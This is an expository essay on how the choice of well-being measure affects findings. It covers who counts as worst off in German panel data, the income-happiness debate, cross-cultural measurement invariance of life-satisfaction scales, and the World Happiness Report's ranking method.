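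### Who is worst off in Germany

The economists Decancq and Neumann (2014), in *Does the Choice of Well-Being Measure Matter Empirically?*, looked at how far the choice changes the answer to a practical question, namely who in a society is worst off. They took 14,027 people aged 25 and over from the 2010 wave of the German Socio-Economic Panel, a large household survey, and scored each of them in five ways:

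- income, after taxes and benefits and adjusted for the size of the household
- a composite index, which is a weighted average of income, health and whether the person is unemployed
- life satisfaction, from a single question answered from 0 to 10
- equivalent income, with perfect health and not being unemployed as the reference conditions
- a utility measure, which uses the same preferences as equivalent income but also takes account of how willing each person is to take risks

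In this sample, 9.2% of people rated their satisfaction at 4 or lower. Decancq and Neumann therefore counted the lowest 9.2% on each measure as the worst off, and compared the five groups.

| | Monthly income | Health (0–100) | Unemployed | Disabled | Average age | Life satisfaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | €1,705 | 76 | 6% | 16% | 54 | 7.0 |
| Worst off on income | €619 | 71 | 33% | 18% | 54 | 5.8 |
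| Worst off on the composite index | €980 | 59 | 70% | 32% | 53 | 5.4 |
| Worst off on life satisfaction | €1,317 | 58 | 17% | 30% | 55 | 3.0 |
| Worst off on equivalent income | €1,125 | 37 | 24% | 59% | 63 | 5.2 |
| Worst off on the utility measure | €1,166 | 37 | 22% | 57% | 63 | 5.4 |

A government that wanted to help the worst off would spend most of its money on unemployed people if it used the composite index, and on disabled people, many of them pensioners, if it used equivalent income. The people with the lowest life satisfaction feel sad more often and view themselves more negatively than any other group, though they are not especially poor.

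Only 0.87% of the sample were among the worst off on all five measures, compared with the 9.2% expected if the measures agreed perfectly. More than 24% were among the worst off on at least one. Income and life satisfaction overlapped least, and nearly four in five of the people worst off on income were not among the worst off on life satisfaction.

The rank correlation between income and life satisfaction was only 0.25, and between income and the composite index it was 0.51. Even measures with a high rank correlation can disagree about who is worst off. The composite index correlated at more than 0.9 with both equivalent income and the utility measure, but only about 55% of the people who were worst off on the composite index were also worst off on equivalent income. The composite index gives unemployment so much weight that every unemployed person ranks near the bottom, while the measures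 based on preferences spread the same people across the lower half. Few people are unemployed, so this hardly affects the overall correlation, but it greatly changes who is in the bottom tenth.

These figures probably exaggerate the disagreement in one respect, because answers to a single satisfaction question are noisy and some people would move in or out of the bottom tenth if asked again a month later. They understate it in another, because the composite index, equivalent income and the utility measure all use the same three ingredients, and Decancq and Neumann had to estimate people's preferences from their life satisfaction answers, averaged over broad groups defined by sex, age and whether the person lived with a partner. Independent measures would probably agree less. The comparison also leaves out capability, and its only measure of feeling is crude and is not one of the five measures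 compared. Decancq and Neumann present the comparison as an illustration and do not claim that the result holds everywhere, though they cite earlier comparisons in Russia, Peru and India that also found little overlap.

On each of the five measures, the worst off are less healthy than the average German and much more likely to be unemployed. This is true even for income and life satisfaction, whose scores do not include health or unemployment. So the measures mostly agree about which things go with a bad life, but they differ enough in how much each one counts to identify different people as the worst off.

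### Income and happiness

Alexandrova's evidence against the scientists' reply comes from research on income. Kahneman and Deaton (2010), in *High income improves evaluation of life but not emotional well-being*, analysed more than 450,000 responses to a daily Gallup survey of US residents. Respondents rated their lives on the Cantril ladder and answered yes or no to whether they had felt emotions such as enjoyment, worry and stress during a lot of the previous day.

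Average ladder scores rose by a similar amount with each doubling of income, and they were still rising well above $120,000 a year. Emotional well-being also rose with income, but only up to about $75,000. Kahneman and Deaton concluded that high income "buys life satisfaction but not happiness". If they are right, someone earning $90,000 and considering a better-paid job should want to know which of the two matters for her well-being.

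Kahneman and Deaton found similar contrasts when they compared other circumstances with the effect of a roughly fourfold difference in income. Having a headache the previous day was associated with a loss of positive feeling about four and a half times as large as the gain from the higher income. On the ladder, the headache mattered somewhat less than the income difference. College graduates placed themselves clearly higher on the ladder, but reported almost no more positive feeling and more stress. Kahneman and Deaton point out that some of the contrast for headaches arises because the questions about headaches and emotions both referred to the previous day.

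The income result did not hold up in its original form. Killingsworth (2021), in *Experienced well-being rises with income, even above $75,000 per year*, suspected that the yes-or-no questions missed differences among people with high incomes. Well over 80% of these people's answers about positive feelings were already the best possible answer, so the survey could not register it if they felt even better. Killingsworth instead used experience sampling, collecting about 1.7 million smartphone reports from 33,391 employed US adults on a continuous scale from "Very bad" to "Very good". Average feeling rose with the logarithm of income at practically the same rate above $80,000 as below it, with no sign of a plateau. Life satisfaction also rose throughout. His participants were not a representative sample, though their incomes closely matched the US census.

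Kahneman and Killingsworth then reanalysed Killingsworth's data, with the psychologist Barbara Mellers as a facilitator. Killingsworth, Kahneman and Mellers (2023), in *Income and emotional well-being*, report that both earlier results were partly right. Among the least happy 15 to 20% of people, feelings improved with income up to about $100,000 and hardly at all beyond that. In the middle of the distribution they improved steadily, and among the happiest 30% they improved faster above $100,000 than below. The paper compares the 2010 questions to a dementia test that nearly every healthy person passes, because the questions could detect degrees of unhappiness but not degrees of happiness. Deaton took no part in this work, and the paper warns readers not to assume that he endorses it.

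Other researchers have since disputed the threshold. Arslan (2024), in *The miseries that remain may yet be alleviated*, objects that Killingsworth and colleagues took the $100,000 figure from the 2010 study, adjusted for inflation, instead of estimating it from the new data. When he estimated the shape of the curve from the data, he found no strong evidence that it flattens even for the unhappiest people, except perhaps above $200,000, where there are few observations. Bennedsen (2024), in *Income and emotional well-being*, kept the assumption of a single break but estimated its location from the data. He found the break somewhere between $175,000 and $250,000, with a plateau above it at every level of happiness. The evidence for this plateau is limited because only three of the fifteen income brackets, containing about 9% of the participants, lie above the break. He says the question needs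 more research.

In Killingsworth's data, then, average feeling keeps rising with income well past $75,000 however researchers analyse it, and what happens above $200,000 is uncertain. But *Money Does Not Always Buy Happiness, but Are Richer People Less Happy* lists analyses of the American Time Use Survey that found no relationship between income and daily happiness, and a replication in the German panel. All of these studies compare different people at different incomes, so they can't show how a pay rise would affect any one person.

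Even where a relationship between income and well-being exists, it is weak. In Killingsworth's data, the correlation with the logarithm of income was 0.09 for feeling and 0.17 for life satisfaction, so income accounts for less than 1% of the variation between people in feeling and about 3% in life satisfaction. Median happiness differed by about five points out of 100 between people with household incomes of $15,000 and $250,000.

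Alexandrova's example is therefore weaker than when she used it, because it is no longer clear that income stops mattering for one construct while it continues to matter for the other. But the correlations suggest that income still matters about twice as much for satisfaction, and someone deciding whether to give up time with friends for a higher salary needs to know how much it matters.

The dispute also shows that some disagreements between measures have nothing to do with values. Kahneman and Killingsworth agreed that they had been trying to measure the same construct, and much of their conflict came from the format of the questions. Better instruments can resolve that kind of disagreement without a value judgment, but they cannot settle whether a ladder score or a day without headaches is the better guide to how someone's life is going.

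### Ranking countries

Noise matters less in comparisons between countries, because each country's score is an average over many people. But the choice of measure can still affect whether a country appears to be doing well or badly. When Kahneman and Deaton compared the United States with about 150 other countries, it came ninth on the ladder and fifth on happiness, but 33rd on smiling, 69th on freedom from sadness and 89th on freedom from worry. It also had the fifth-highest level of stress.

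The differences become more systematic when researchers ask about meaning. In *Residents of Poor Nations Have a Greater Sense of Meaning in Life Than Residents of Wealthy Nations*, Shigehiro Oishi and Ed Diener (2014) used Gallup data from 132 countries. People in rich countries were more satisfied with their lives, as in most such surveys, but people in poor countries were more likely to say that their lives had an important purpose or meaning. Oishi and Diener traced part of this difference to the larger role of religion in daily life in poorer countries. On their figures, whether people in rich or poor countries generally do better depends on whether a researcher puts satisfaction or meaning first.

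Results from the Global Flourishing Study also suggest that the choice of measure matters. VanderWeele and his colleagues follow more than 200,000 people in 22 countries and Hong Kong, using the flourishing questions he developed at Harvard, and they published their first results in 2025. Indonesia had the highest average across the five areas of his shorter measure, and Japan had the lowest. In the *World Happiness Report* of the same year, which relies on the ladder, Japan ranked well above Indonesia. Israel was near the top of both rankings, so one is not simply the reverse of the other.

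Indonesians and Japanese may use rating scales differently, which could explain some of the gap between the two countries on a single measure. That difference would not as easily explain why one country is ahead on the ladder and behind on flourishing, unless people's answering habits also vary with the kind of question.

### Combining the measures

If the measures disagree, it seems reasonable to combine them all in an index. An invented example shows what happens to the disagreement. Three people have scores out of 10 for life satisfaction, hedonic balance and capability, and a researcher combines each person's scores using three different sets of weights. The weights in each set add up to one, and when one measure has a weight of a half, the other two have a quarter each.

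| | Life satisfaction | Hedonic balance | Capability | Equal weights | Half on satisfaction | Half on hedonic balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5.67 | **6.25** | 5.25 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 4 | 5.67 | 5.50 | **6.25** |
| C | 4 | 5 | 9 | **6.00** | 5.50 | 5.75 |

C is best off if the three measures have equal weights, A if satisfaction has half the weight, and B if hedonic balance has half. Smaller changes in the weights also affect the ranking. If the other two measures share the remaining weight equally, A overtakes C once satisfaction has more than about 38%, and B overtakes C once hedonic balance has more than 40%. Few people have views about well-being precise enough to choose between a weight of 33% and one of 40%, but that choice can change who comes first. If the researcher thinks a life is only as good as its weakest part, all three people are equally well off, because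 the lowest score of each is 4.

An index still depends on a value judgment, which is made in choosing the weights and the rule for combining the scores. Even someone who uses equal weights is claiming that a point of satisfaction is worth exactly as much as a point of capability. Taking the weights from a statistical procedure is no better. Decancq and Neumann used principal component analysis, which finds the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the variation in the data. It gave income a weight of 0.41, health 0.24 and unemployment 0.35. The method gives more weight to measures that vary a lot or vary together, so health could get a low weight however much people care about it. Decancq and Neumann use the method but quote another economist's warning against "entrusting a mathematical algorithm with a fundamentally normative task".

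An index also applies the same weights to everyone, so it might rate B worse off after she gladly swaps some of her good moods for a greater range of opportunities. Decancq and Neumann call such an index paternalistic because it can overrule a person's own well-informed view of which life is better for her. They prefer measures based on each person's preferences. Those avoid common weights but, as the case of Ana and Ben showed, they require someone to choose reference conditions.

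Some comparisons don't depend on the weights. If D scored higher than A on all three measures, D would rank higher on any index that treats a higher score on each measure as better. Decancq and Neumann expect such cases to be rare, especially when researchers include many aspects of life. In the example, each of the three people scores lower than each of the others on at least one measure.

### Checking scales against other scales

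Psychologists normally test whether a questionnaire measures what it should by checking whether its scores relate to other things as expected, given what they already know about the construct. They call this validation. Alexandrova thinks it is a wise idea, but in *Is Well-being a Number?* she argues that researchers fall short of it in practice. In her account, they mostly test a new well-being questionnaire against similar questionnaires or behaviour that is easy to observe.

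Agreement between two questionnaires, like consistency within one, doesn't show that they measure well-being. Two satisfaction scales will both give a habitual complainer a low score, whether or not he is badly off. A third scale that correlates with both would add no evidence that any of them measures well-being.

Even a correlation between different constructs is hard to interpret. In the German data, Decancq and Neumann subtracted how often people had felt sad in the past month from how often they had felt happy, and the result had a rank correlation of 0.50 with life satisfaction. Feelings may be an important part of what people consider when they judge their lives, or respondents may not clearly distinguish questions about feelings from questions about life satisfaction, and so give much the same answer to both. Decancq and Neumann say they can't tell which. If respondents don't distinguish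 the questions, the correlation mostly reflects how people answer surveys and is very weak evidence about well-being.

Checking questionnaires against other evidence would help with only part of the problem. If satisfied people live longer and recover faster from illness, that suggests their answers reflect something real about their lives. But cheerful people may live longer too, and if they do, longevity is no reason to prefer satisfaction to good feeling as a measure of well-being. To choose between them, a psychologist would need cases in which she already knows who is doing well, and in the disputed cases she cannot know this without some theory of well-being. Alexandrova complains that psychologists exclude such theories from their evidence because they regard them as unscientific, and so treat a philosophical question as a technical one.

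### Adjusting theory and measurement together

In *Well-Being Coherentism* (2022), the philosopher Gil Hersch argues that philosophers and social scientists both approach the measurement of well-being in the wrong order. Philosophers tend to assume that we need the right theory of well-being before we can measure it, while social scientists tend to develop measures without any theory. Hersch proposes coherentism, the view that researchers should use theory and measurement to correct each other and treat neither as the foundation.

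The model is the history of temperature measurement. Nobody could check the first thermometers against the true temperature, because there was no other way to measure it. Scientists started from the rough sense that some things feel hotter than others and built instruments that mostly agreed with it. They then trusted the instruments over their sensations where the two conflicted. Later they used theories of heat to improve the instruments, so each stage corrected something an earlier one had relied on.

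Two well-being researchers have already changed their theories after years of working with the measures, as coherentism recommends. Kahneman moved from momentary feeling towards life satisfaction, and Diener's collaborator at Replication Index moved from life satisfaction towards hedonic measures.

But the two of them moved in roughly opposite directions, which is a reason to doubt that the process will end in agreement. A hedonist and a life-satisfaction theorist could each keep adjusting their theory and instruments until everything fitted together, and still disagree about the tortured artist. Early mercury and alcohol thermometers also gave different readings between the same fixed points. Physicists could choose between them because they found instruments whose readings agreed closely, and because a theory of heat eventually explained why. Well-being researchers have nothing comparable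 so far, and the 0.87% in the German data does not suggest they are close.

Coherentism improves on simple correlation because it uses philosophical judgments about cases in testing a measure, so it cannot replace value judgments. When a researcher revises a measure because it gives the wrong result about some person, she is relying on her opinion that the person is doing well or badly. *A reformed division of labor for the science of well-being* (2022) compares approaches based on theory, evidence and coherence, finds difficulties with each, and recommends combining the best of theory and coherence. This combination would still leave researchers relying on theories of what is good for people.

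### Indicators that every theory accepts

*The markers of wellbeing* (Taylor, 2015) proposes a more modest approach, which is to leave the theoretical dispute alone and look for signs of well-being that all sides can accept. A marker has to be a reliable sign of well-being according to each of the main theories, but it does not have to be part of what well-being consists in.

Hedonists value health because illness usually hurts. Desire theorists value it because most people want it and need it to get the other things they want. Many objective lists include it in its own right, and life satisfaction theorists can value it because ill people tend to be less satisfied with their lives. Supporters of all four theories can back a policy that makes people healthier, though for different reasons.

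The theories' different reasons for accepting the markers begin to matter when a policy improves one marker and worsens another. Suppose a drug relieves a man's chronic pain but leaves him too drowsy to finish the book he has been writing for ten years. A hedonist will probably recommend the drug. A desire theorist will want to know how much the book means to him compared with being free of pain, and an objective-list theorist may put achievement first. All of them accept pain relief and success in one's projects as markers, but they weigh them differently, so their agreement doesn't help the man decide. Like the index, the list of markers doesn't settle how to weigh its components, though Taylor doesn't claim that it does.

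Markers also work less well for unusual people. Friendship may be a reliable sign of well-being for most people on every theory, but a contented hermit is an exception on at least two of them. An adviser who relied on markers would be right on average but might be wrong about him. This is often acceptable in public policy, but it is more worrying in advice to one person, who may have told the adviser that he likes being alone.

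### Findings that hold on every measure

A finding is robust if it holds on every measure or theory of well-being under consideration. Someone who relies on a robust finding doesn't have to choose between those measures or theories, so the second step of the argument against learning from well-being science doesn't apply to that finding.

The most convincing cases of agreement involve severe deprivation, especially in childhood. Alexandrova's example is the unaccompanied refugee children who were wandering around Europe in winter when she wrote. She thinks it is impossible to put a number on each child's overall well-being, because the children are all different. But by and large they all need safety, food and care, and when they have none of these their well-being is very low. A hedonist, a desire theorist and a defender of any sensible list of goods would agree with her.

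Good experimental evidence also shows that early neglect does lasting harm. In the Bucharest Early Intervention Project, American researchers randomly assigned 136 young children living in Romanian institutions either to foster care or to the usual institutional care. The children in foster care later had higher IQ scores, more secure attachments to their caregivers, and fewer anxiety and depressive disorders. These outcomes matter for capability, relationships and how the children feel, so the choice between measures hardly affects the conclusion. The researchers could not ask toddlers how satisfied they were with their lives, but it would be surprising if the neglected children turned out to be more satisfied as adults.

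The measures also agree in less extreme cases. Kahneman and Deaton report that, with few exceptions, the circumstances they studied went with better scores on the ladder and all three of their emotional measures, or with worse scores on all four. Illness, loneliness and divorce went with worse scores, and having health insurance went with better ones. In the German data, too, poor health and unemployment were more common among the worst off on every measure. So a system that learned only from findings like these could know a good deal about what tends to be bad for people without knowing which theory of well-being is true.

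The size of the effects varied between measures in Kahneman and Deaton's results, and most hard choices depend on sizes. Someone deciding whether to do a degree, have a child, look after an ill parent or move abroad for a better job has to give up one good thing to get another. People rarely need advice when one option is better on every measure, so the difficult questions tend to be those on which the measures disagree. In Kahneman and Deaton's data, having children at home went with slightly more positive feeling, but also with more worry, sadness and stress and a slightly lower position on the ladder. Whether children would make a would-be parent's life better could therefore depend on the measure, and Kahneman and Deaton did not ask about meaning, which many parents would mention first.

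A finding can also be robust only relative to the theories researchers choose to consider. An ascetic who thinks that comfort corrupts people might deny that relieving hardship always benefits them. Most researchers would leave his view out, probably rightly, but they would do so because they think he is wrong about what is good for people. This hardly matters for findings about starving children, since almost nobody defends a theory on which they are doing well. It matters more for findings about marriage, religion or paid work, where a theory that some researchers consider eccentric may be common sense to the people they study.

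## Do well-being scales measure the same thing in different cultures?

Common sense about marriage, religion and work varies between societies, and most research on well-being comes from only a few of them. Diener and his colleagues developed the Satisfaction With Life Scale with students and older people in the United States. Hopwood, Son and colleagues (2026) report in *Life satisfaction in three Namibian cultures* that a recent meta-analysis of life satisfaction covered 462 studies, of which 83% came from Western countries and only two from sub-Saharan Africa. An AI that learned from this research might assume that what satisfies Westerners also satisfies everyone else.

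Suppose that people in one country average 26 on Diener's scale and people in another average 20. The first group may really be more satisfied with their lives, but there are other possibilities:

- People may use the scale differently. If it is rude to boast in the second country, its people may avoid strong agreement however satisfied they are.
- The items may not hang together in the same way. A statement that reflects satisfaction in one country may reflect something else in the other.
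- People in the second country may not think that satisfaction is what makes a life good. The scale could then measure satisfaction perfectly in both countries and still be a poor guide to which people are living better.

Psychologists have statistical tests that help with response habits and with the items. No such test can show what a good life is.

### Three levels of invariance

A scale has measurement invariance if its items work in the same way in different groups. To test for this, researchers assume that each person has some level of satisfaction that nobody can observe directly, and that each answer depends on it:

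*answer* = *τ* + *λ* × *satisfaction* + *error*

Each item has its own loading *λ* and intercept *τ*. The loading is how much the answer rises when satisfaction rises by one unit. The intercept is the answer we would expect from someone at a fixed reference level of satisfaction. Researchers require more and more of these numbers to be equal across groups and check at each step whether the model still fits the data.

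- Configural invariance means that the same items reflect the same underlying thing in each group, though perhaps to different degrees. It allows researchers to speak of life satisfaction in every group, but not to compare any numbers.
- Metric invariance means that the loadings are also equal. Researchers can then compare relationships, such as whether income goes with satisfaction more closely in Poland than in Peru.
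- Scalar invariance means that the intercepts are equal too. Researchers need this to compare averages, so a ranking of countries depends on it.

Suppose people in two countries are equally satisfied, but people in one of them consider it boastful to call anything of their own excellent. They answer one point lower on "The conditions of my life are excellent" and answer the other four items normally. The loadings are the same in both countries, so a researcher will get the right correlation between satisfaction and income. But that item's intercept differs, and their average total score will be a point too low. The test for scalar invariance can detect this because the other four items show no gap.

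If people are just as satisfied but answer one point lower on all five items, the test may not detect the difference. When the loadings are all 1, lowering every intercept by a point has the same effect as lowering everyone's satisfaction by a point. So a scale can pass the strictest of the three tests even when people in one country score lower only because they are more modest about everything.

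### Diener's scale in 65 countries

*Life satisfaction around the world* (Swami, Stieger and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of Diener's scale. The researchers collected answers from 56,968 adults in 65 countries and 40 languages between November 2020 and February 2022, mostly online. They surveyed some countries in more than one language, which gave them 72 national groups to compare. The table gives one measure of how well the model fitted at each step, where 1 is a perfect fit.

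| Groups compared | Configural | Metric | Scalar |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72 national groups | 0.983 | 0.961 | 0.853 |
| 40 languages | 0.987 | 0.972 | 0.885 |
| Women, men and other gender identities | 0.996 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
| Three age groups | 0.994 | 0.993 | 0.985 |

Swami and colleagues allowed the fit to fall by about 0.02 when they made the loadings equal across groups and by about 0.01 when they made the intercepts equal. The scale met both standards for gender and age. For countries and languages, it roughly met the standard for loadings, but making the intercepts equal reduced the fit by about ten times the permitted amount between countries and nearly nine times between languages. Researchers can therefore compare the average scores of men and women with some confidence, but not the ordinary average scores of 65 countries.

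To still be able to compare countries, Swami and colleagues used partial scalar invariance, which requires only some of the items to have equal intercepts. They removed Iraq and Nigeria, which had contributed heavily to the poor fit, and the Arabic-speaking group from the United Arab Emirates, whose answers were too inconsistent to use. They then required equal intercepts for only two items, "In most ways my life is close to my ideal" and "I am satisfied with my life". They concluded that researchers can compare countries with some caution.

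This conclusion is a little stronger than the evidence supports. The fit fell by 0.014, more than the 0.01 they had allowed for scalar invariance, and a second fit index worsened by almost twice the allowed amount. The participants were also volunteers who did not represent their countries. Still, the loadings were similar enough across very different places to suggest that something like life satisfaction exists in all of them.

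The item about excellent conditions varied most between countries. Swami and colleagues suggest that some people may not think they need excellent conditions to be satisfied, or may not even want them, like the nun in the earlier example. Translation may also matter. Six countries used more than one language, and the scale did not reach full scalar invariance between the languages in any of them.

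### Three groups in Namibia

A country can contain several cultures. Hopwood and colleagues used data collected in 2019 from 1,912 adults in Namibia: 645 Khoekhoe speakers, 678 Oshiwambo speakers from the largely rural north, and 589 English speakers in and around the capital, Windhoek.

Among the Oshiwambo speakers, answers to "If I could live my life over, I would change almost nothing" were almost unrelated to answers to the other four items. The relationship was also weak in the other two groups. "Live my life over" is an English idiom, and people who don't know it may find the idea very odd. The translators struggled with the item, and participants took longer to answer it and asked the interviewers more questions about it.

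When Hopwood and colleagues removed the item, the remaining four passed the tests for metric and scalar invariance. English speakers had the highest average, at 4.55 on the 1-to-7 scale, compared with 3.70 for Khoekhoe speakers and 3.62 for Oshiwambo speakers. Part of this gap may come from the survey method, because English speakers filled in a paper form, while interviewers read the questions aloud to everyone else. People may be more willing to report satisfaction on paper than to a stranger in person.

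The correlation between income and satisfaction also differed. It was 0.33 among Khoekhoe speakers and 0.29 among English speakers, but only 0.15 among Oshiwambo speakers. For health, the correlations were 0.23, 0.23 and 0.07, and the last is too small to distinguish from zero. Hopwood and colleagues suggest that relationships, obligations to the community and spiritual life may matter more to people who live on traditional homesteads with communal land. This is plausible, but the survey did not ask about those things. A system that had learned the correlation between health and satisfaction from Western data would be wrong about the Oshiwambo speakers. Language models do predict people's satisfaction less accurately in some countries than in others.

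### Positive and negative feeling in Europe

Measures of feeling have similar problems, even within one continent. *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* (Sortheix and Weber, 2023) used data from the European Social Survey, which interviews representative national samples face to face. In 2006 and 2012, the survey asked around 50,000 people in 24 to 29 countries how much of the past week they had felt happy, sad, lonely, anxious and so on.

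The loadings were equal almost everywhere, with exceptions for negative feeling in Denmark and Finland. Full scalar invariance failed for both positive and negative feeling, but partial invariance held. Researchers can therefore compare countries if they use a statistical model to correct the scores, but not if they simply average people's answers. The correction moved some countries up or down, but the corrected and uncorrected rankings remained similar, with correlations between 0.89 and 0.96. However, Raudenská had earlier applied a different method to the same three questions about positive feeling and obtained a different ranking. Sortheix and Weber attribute such differences to reasonable choices that analysts make.

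One of those choices was to drop one of the survey's four questions about positive feeling. Sortheix and Weber kept the questions about being happy, enjoying life and having a lot of energy. They dropped the one about feeling "calm and peaceful" because the answers were partly connected with negative feeling and caused problems for the model. This was a sensible way to get a comparable scale, as was removing an idiom that people in Namibia did not understand. But people did understand the question about calm. Dropping it made the measure of positive feeling more comparable but also narrower, and some people may care more about calm than about having a lot of energy.

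### Which feelings people want

The psychologist Jeanne Tsai studied this possibility in a 2006 paper with Brian Knutson and Helene Fung, *Cultural Variation in Affect Valuation*, which distinguished how people actually feel from how they would ideally like to feel. The researchers asked European American, Asian American and Hong Kong Chinese participants about both. After allowing for how people actually felt, both American groups valued excitement and similar feelings more than the Hong Kong Chinese did. The Hong Kong Chinese and Asian Americans valued calm more than European Americans did. In all three groups, people whose actual feelings were further from their ideal were more likely to be depressed.

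In a later study, Tsai and her colleagues found that popular children's storybooks showed more excited faces in the United States than in Taiwan. Children who heard exciting stories also became more interested in exciting activities than children who heard calm stories. So people seem to learn some of their ideals about how to feel from their culture.

These differences between Asian and Western preferences for calm and excitement are a matter of degree. When Gallup asked people around the world whether they would prefer a calm life or an exciting one, most people in nearly every country chose calm, according to the 2022 *World Happiness Report*. But the differences still matter for measurement. If a scale of positive feeling gives points for energy and none for calm, a person who prefers calm may get a low score even if she spends her days exactly as she would like.

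### Happiness that depends on other people

Diener's items are all about one person's life and how close it comes to her own ideal. In *Interdependent Happiness*, Hitokoto and Uchida (2015) propose a different conception of happiness for people who see themselves mainly in terms of their relationships. In their view, such people are happy when they are in harmony with others, free from disturbance, and doing about as well as the people around them. Respondents say, for example, whether they believe they and the people close to them are happy, and whether they can do what they want without causing trouble for others. The scale has nine items, each scored from 1 to 5, for a total between 9 and 45.

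In four studies, Hitokoto and Uchida found that scores on the new scale explained more of the differences in subjective well-being among Japanese students than among American students. The scale was also related to subjective well-being among working adults in the United States, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and in the more collectivist regions of Japan. In the scale's instruction sheet, Hitokoto and Uchida (2025) report that it correlates more strongly with general measures of happiness in Asia than in the West, and in rural Japan than in Japanese cities. Mosca, Maricchiolo and colleagues (2021) found that the scale is closely connected to Diener's but not redundant with it.

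This research shows that harmony is more closely associated with subjective well-being in some places than in others. It is less clear whether the research shows what well-being consists of for Japanese people. Hitokoto and Uchida tested their scale partly by how well it predicted established measures such as Diener's. If Diener's scale is too individualistic to be the right standard in Japan, a strong correlation with it is weak evidence that their scale measures well-being there.

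A scale built around local ideals can also have problems. One item asks whether respondents have reached the same standard of living as the people around them. Someone in a uniformly poor village could strongly agree and get the highest score on that item despite being poor.

### How much happiness people want

Most scales also rest on the assumption that a higher score is better. Krys, Kostoula and colleagues (2024), in *Happiness Maximization Is a WEIRD Way of Living*, tested whether people everywhere share this assumption. WEIRD stands for Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic. The researchers reanalysed two surveys, of 7,167 people in 41 countries and 12,819 people in 49 countries, covering 61 countries in all. Participants completed Diener's scale twice, once for their own lives and once as they thought an ideal or perfect person would answer.

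In the larger survey, 97% of people had an ideal of at least "a little happy", but only about 15% chose the maximum. About a quarter were below the top of the scale but did not want to be happier. Ideals were higher in countries that were richer, more educated, more individualistic, more technologically advanced and more democratic. Krys and colleagues combined these features into one index, which correlated at 0.56 with a country's average ideal, and at 0.51 after they controlled for its people's actual satisfaction.

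Krys and colleagues recognise that people in some countries may avoid the ends of a scale, which could affect their results. But a general reluctance to give high answers would also lower people's ratings of their own lives. People in Latin America rated their own lives highly, as people in north-western Europe did, yet their ideals were significantly lower. A more serious problem is that the study compares country averages on a scale that fails the test for full scalar invariance, so the exact size of the differences is uncertain. What people think about a "perfect person" may also differ from what they want for themselves.

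A large majority of people do not seem to want as much satisfaction as possible. Participants in the UK also preferred to be a step or two below the top of the Cantril ladder, so this is not limited to poorer countries. Krys and colleagues conclude that researchers should treat happiness as only one part of subjective well-being, along with meaning, harmony and spirituality, and should expect the mixture to differ between people and cultures. Under the approach they criticise, meaning counts only if it makes people more satisfied or improves their feelings, so a meaningful but only moderately happy life could never get a high score.

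### One good or several

If a scale passes every test of invariance, researchers can reasonably compare its scores across cultures, but they still need a reason to think that what it measures is good for people. Height, for example, can be measured in the same way in every country, but that doesn't show that taller people have better lives. Conversely, researchers in two countries could each design a scale that captures a good life there very well, but the two scales might have no items in common and their scores might not be comparable.

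If harmony is more important to well-being in Japan than in the United States, the same thing may be good for people in both countries, and harmony may be a better way to get it in Japan. Or harmony may itself be part of a good life in Japan, and a smaller part or no part of one in the United States. Uchida and Ogihara (2012), in *Personal or Interpersonal Construal of Happiness*, make a similar distinction between cultural differences in what predicts happiness and in what happiness means. In *What is happiness in Japanese culture?*, a summary of her research, Uchida describes social relationships as a "source" of happiness in Japan, which suggests a shared good. Krys and colleagues are closer to the view that the goods themselves differ.

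Suppose Keiko gets on well with her family and colleagues, lives much as her neighbours do and has no particular worries. She neither agrees nor disagrees with most of Diener's statements, because she thinks there is always something to improve. If satisfaction is what is good for everyone, Keiko's life is going only moderately well, and her harmonious relationships benefit her only as far as they make her more satisfied. If harmony is itself a large part of a good life for her, she is doing very well. She would answer both questionnaires the same way in either case, so more survey data of this kind would not show which view is right.

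Bialowolski, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Differences in Multi-Dimensional Well-Being Among Factory Workers*, surveyed 7,734 workers in Cambodia, China, Mexico, Poland, Sri Lanka and the United States about six areas of their lives. Close relationships had the highest average score in Cambodia and China, but came fifth in the United States. The Cambodian and Chinese workers therefore thought their relationships were going well compared with the rest of their lives, but relationships may not have mattered more to them, since people can give high scores to things they care little about.

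In *Cultural Differences and Philosophical Accounts of Well-Being* (2004), the philosopher Valerie Tiberius considered the inference, made by some psychologists, that cultural differences show there is no universal account of well-being. She distinguished between two questions one might ask. One is which things are good for people, such as friendship or achievement. The other, more abstract question is what it is for anything to be good for someone. The answer to the abstract question could be the same everywhere even if the list of good things varies. Desire theorists, for example, will recommend harmony or independence to people depending on which they want.

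Tiberius's distinction shows that cultural variation alone doesn't establish relativism. It doesn't show which universal account is true, and an abstract account is not always neutral between cultures. Desire theorists hold that each person's wants determine what is good for her. Krys and colleagues describe Islamic traditions in which living well means staying on the right path, which people are thought to forget easily. A believer in such a tradition would not accept that her wants determine what is good for her, even if the theory happened to recommend prayer.

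The choice between these views affects what a system would have to learn. If there is one good with different local sources, the system needs a single measure and plenty of local evidence about causes, such as the weaker relationship between health and satisfaction among Oshiwambo speakers. If the goods differ, it needs a different measure for each culture and may have no way to compare well-being across cultures. Bialowolski and colleagues also describe a mixed view, on which people everywhere have the same basic needs but their importance varies. A system that adopted this view would need to weight the needs differently in each place.

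A researcher who uses the interdependent scale in Japan because people there value harmony is choosing the measure based on Japanese people's opinions about the good life. This may be more respectful than using an American scale, and may seem to avoid imposing researchers' values, but it still relies on opinion. Railton's warning that cultures can teach people to want things that are bad for them applies in Japan as much as anywhere.

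### The World Happiness Report

The *World Happiness Report* faces all of these problems when it ranks countries each year. In *Measurement requires compromises*, Basso and Alexandrova (2025) explain why a measure like this one can't satisfy everyone. They identify four kinds of "drivers", considerations that guide researchers' choices without determining them. Epistemic drivers concern whether a measure accurately captures what it is supposed to, ethical drivers concern the values at stake, pragmatic drivers concern things like cost and ease of use, and metrological drivers concern standardisation and comparison. Improving a measure in one respect often makes it worse in another, so researchers have to find compromises case by case. Their own example is the *World Inequality Report 2022*.

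*Between Thickness and Comparability*, a 2026 conference abstract, applies their framework to the *World Happiness Report*. It argues that the report puts comparability and ease of communication ahead of accuracy and ethical considerations. The ranking depends on the Cantril ladder alone, which leaves open what people should take into account when they judge their lives. The report also uses six other factors, including income, social support and freedom, but only to explain why ladder scores differ. If a country became much more generous but its people gave the same ladder scores, its rank would not change.

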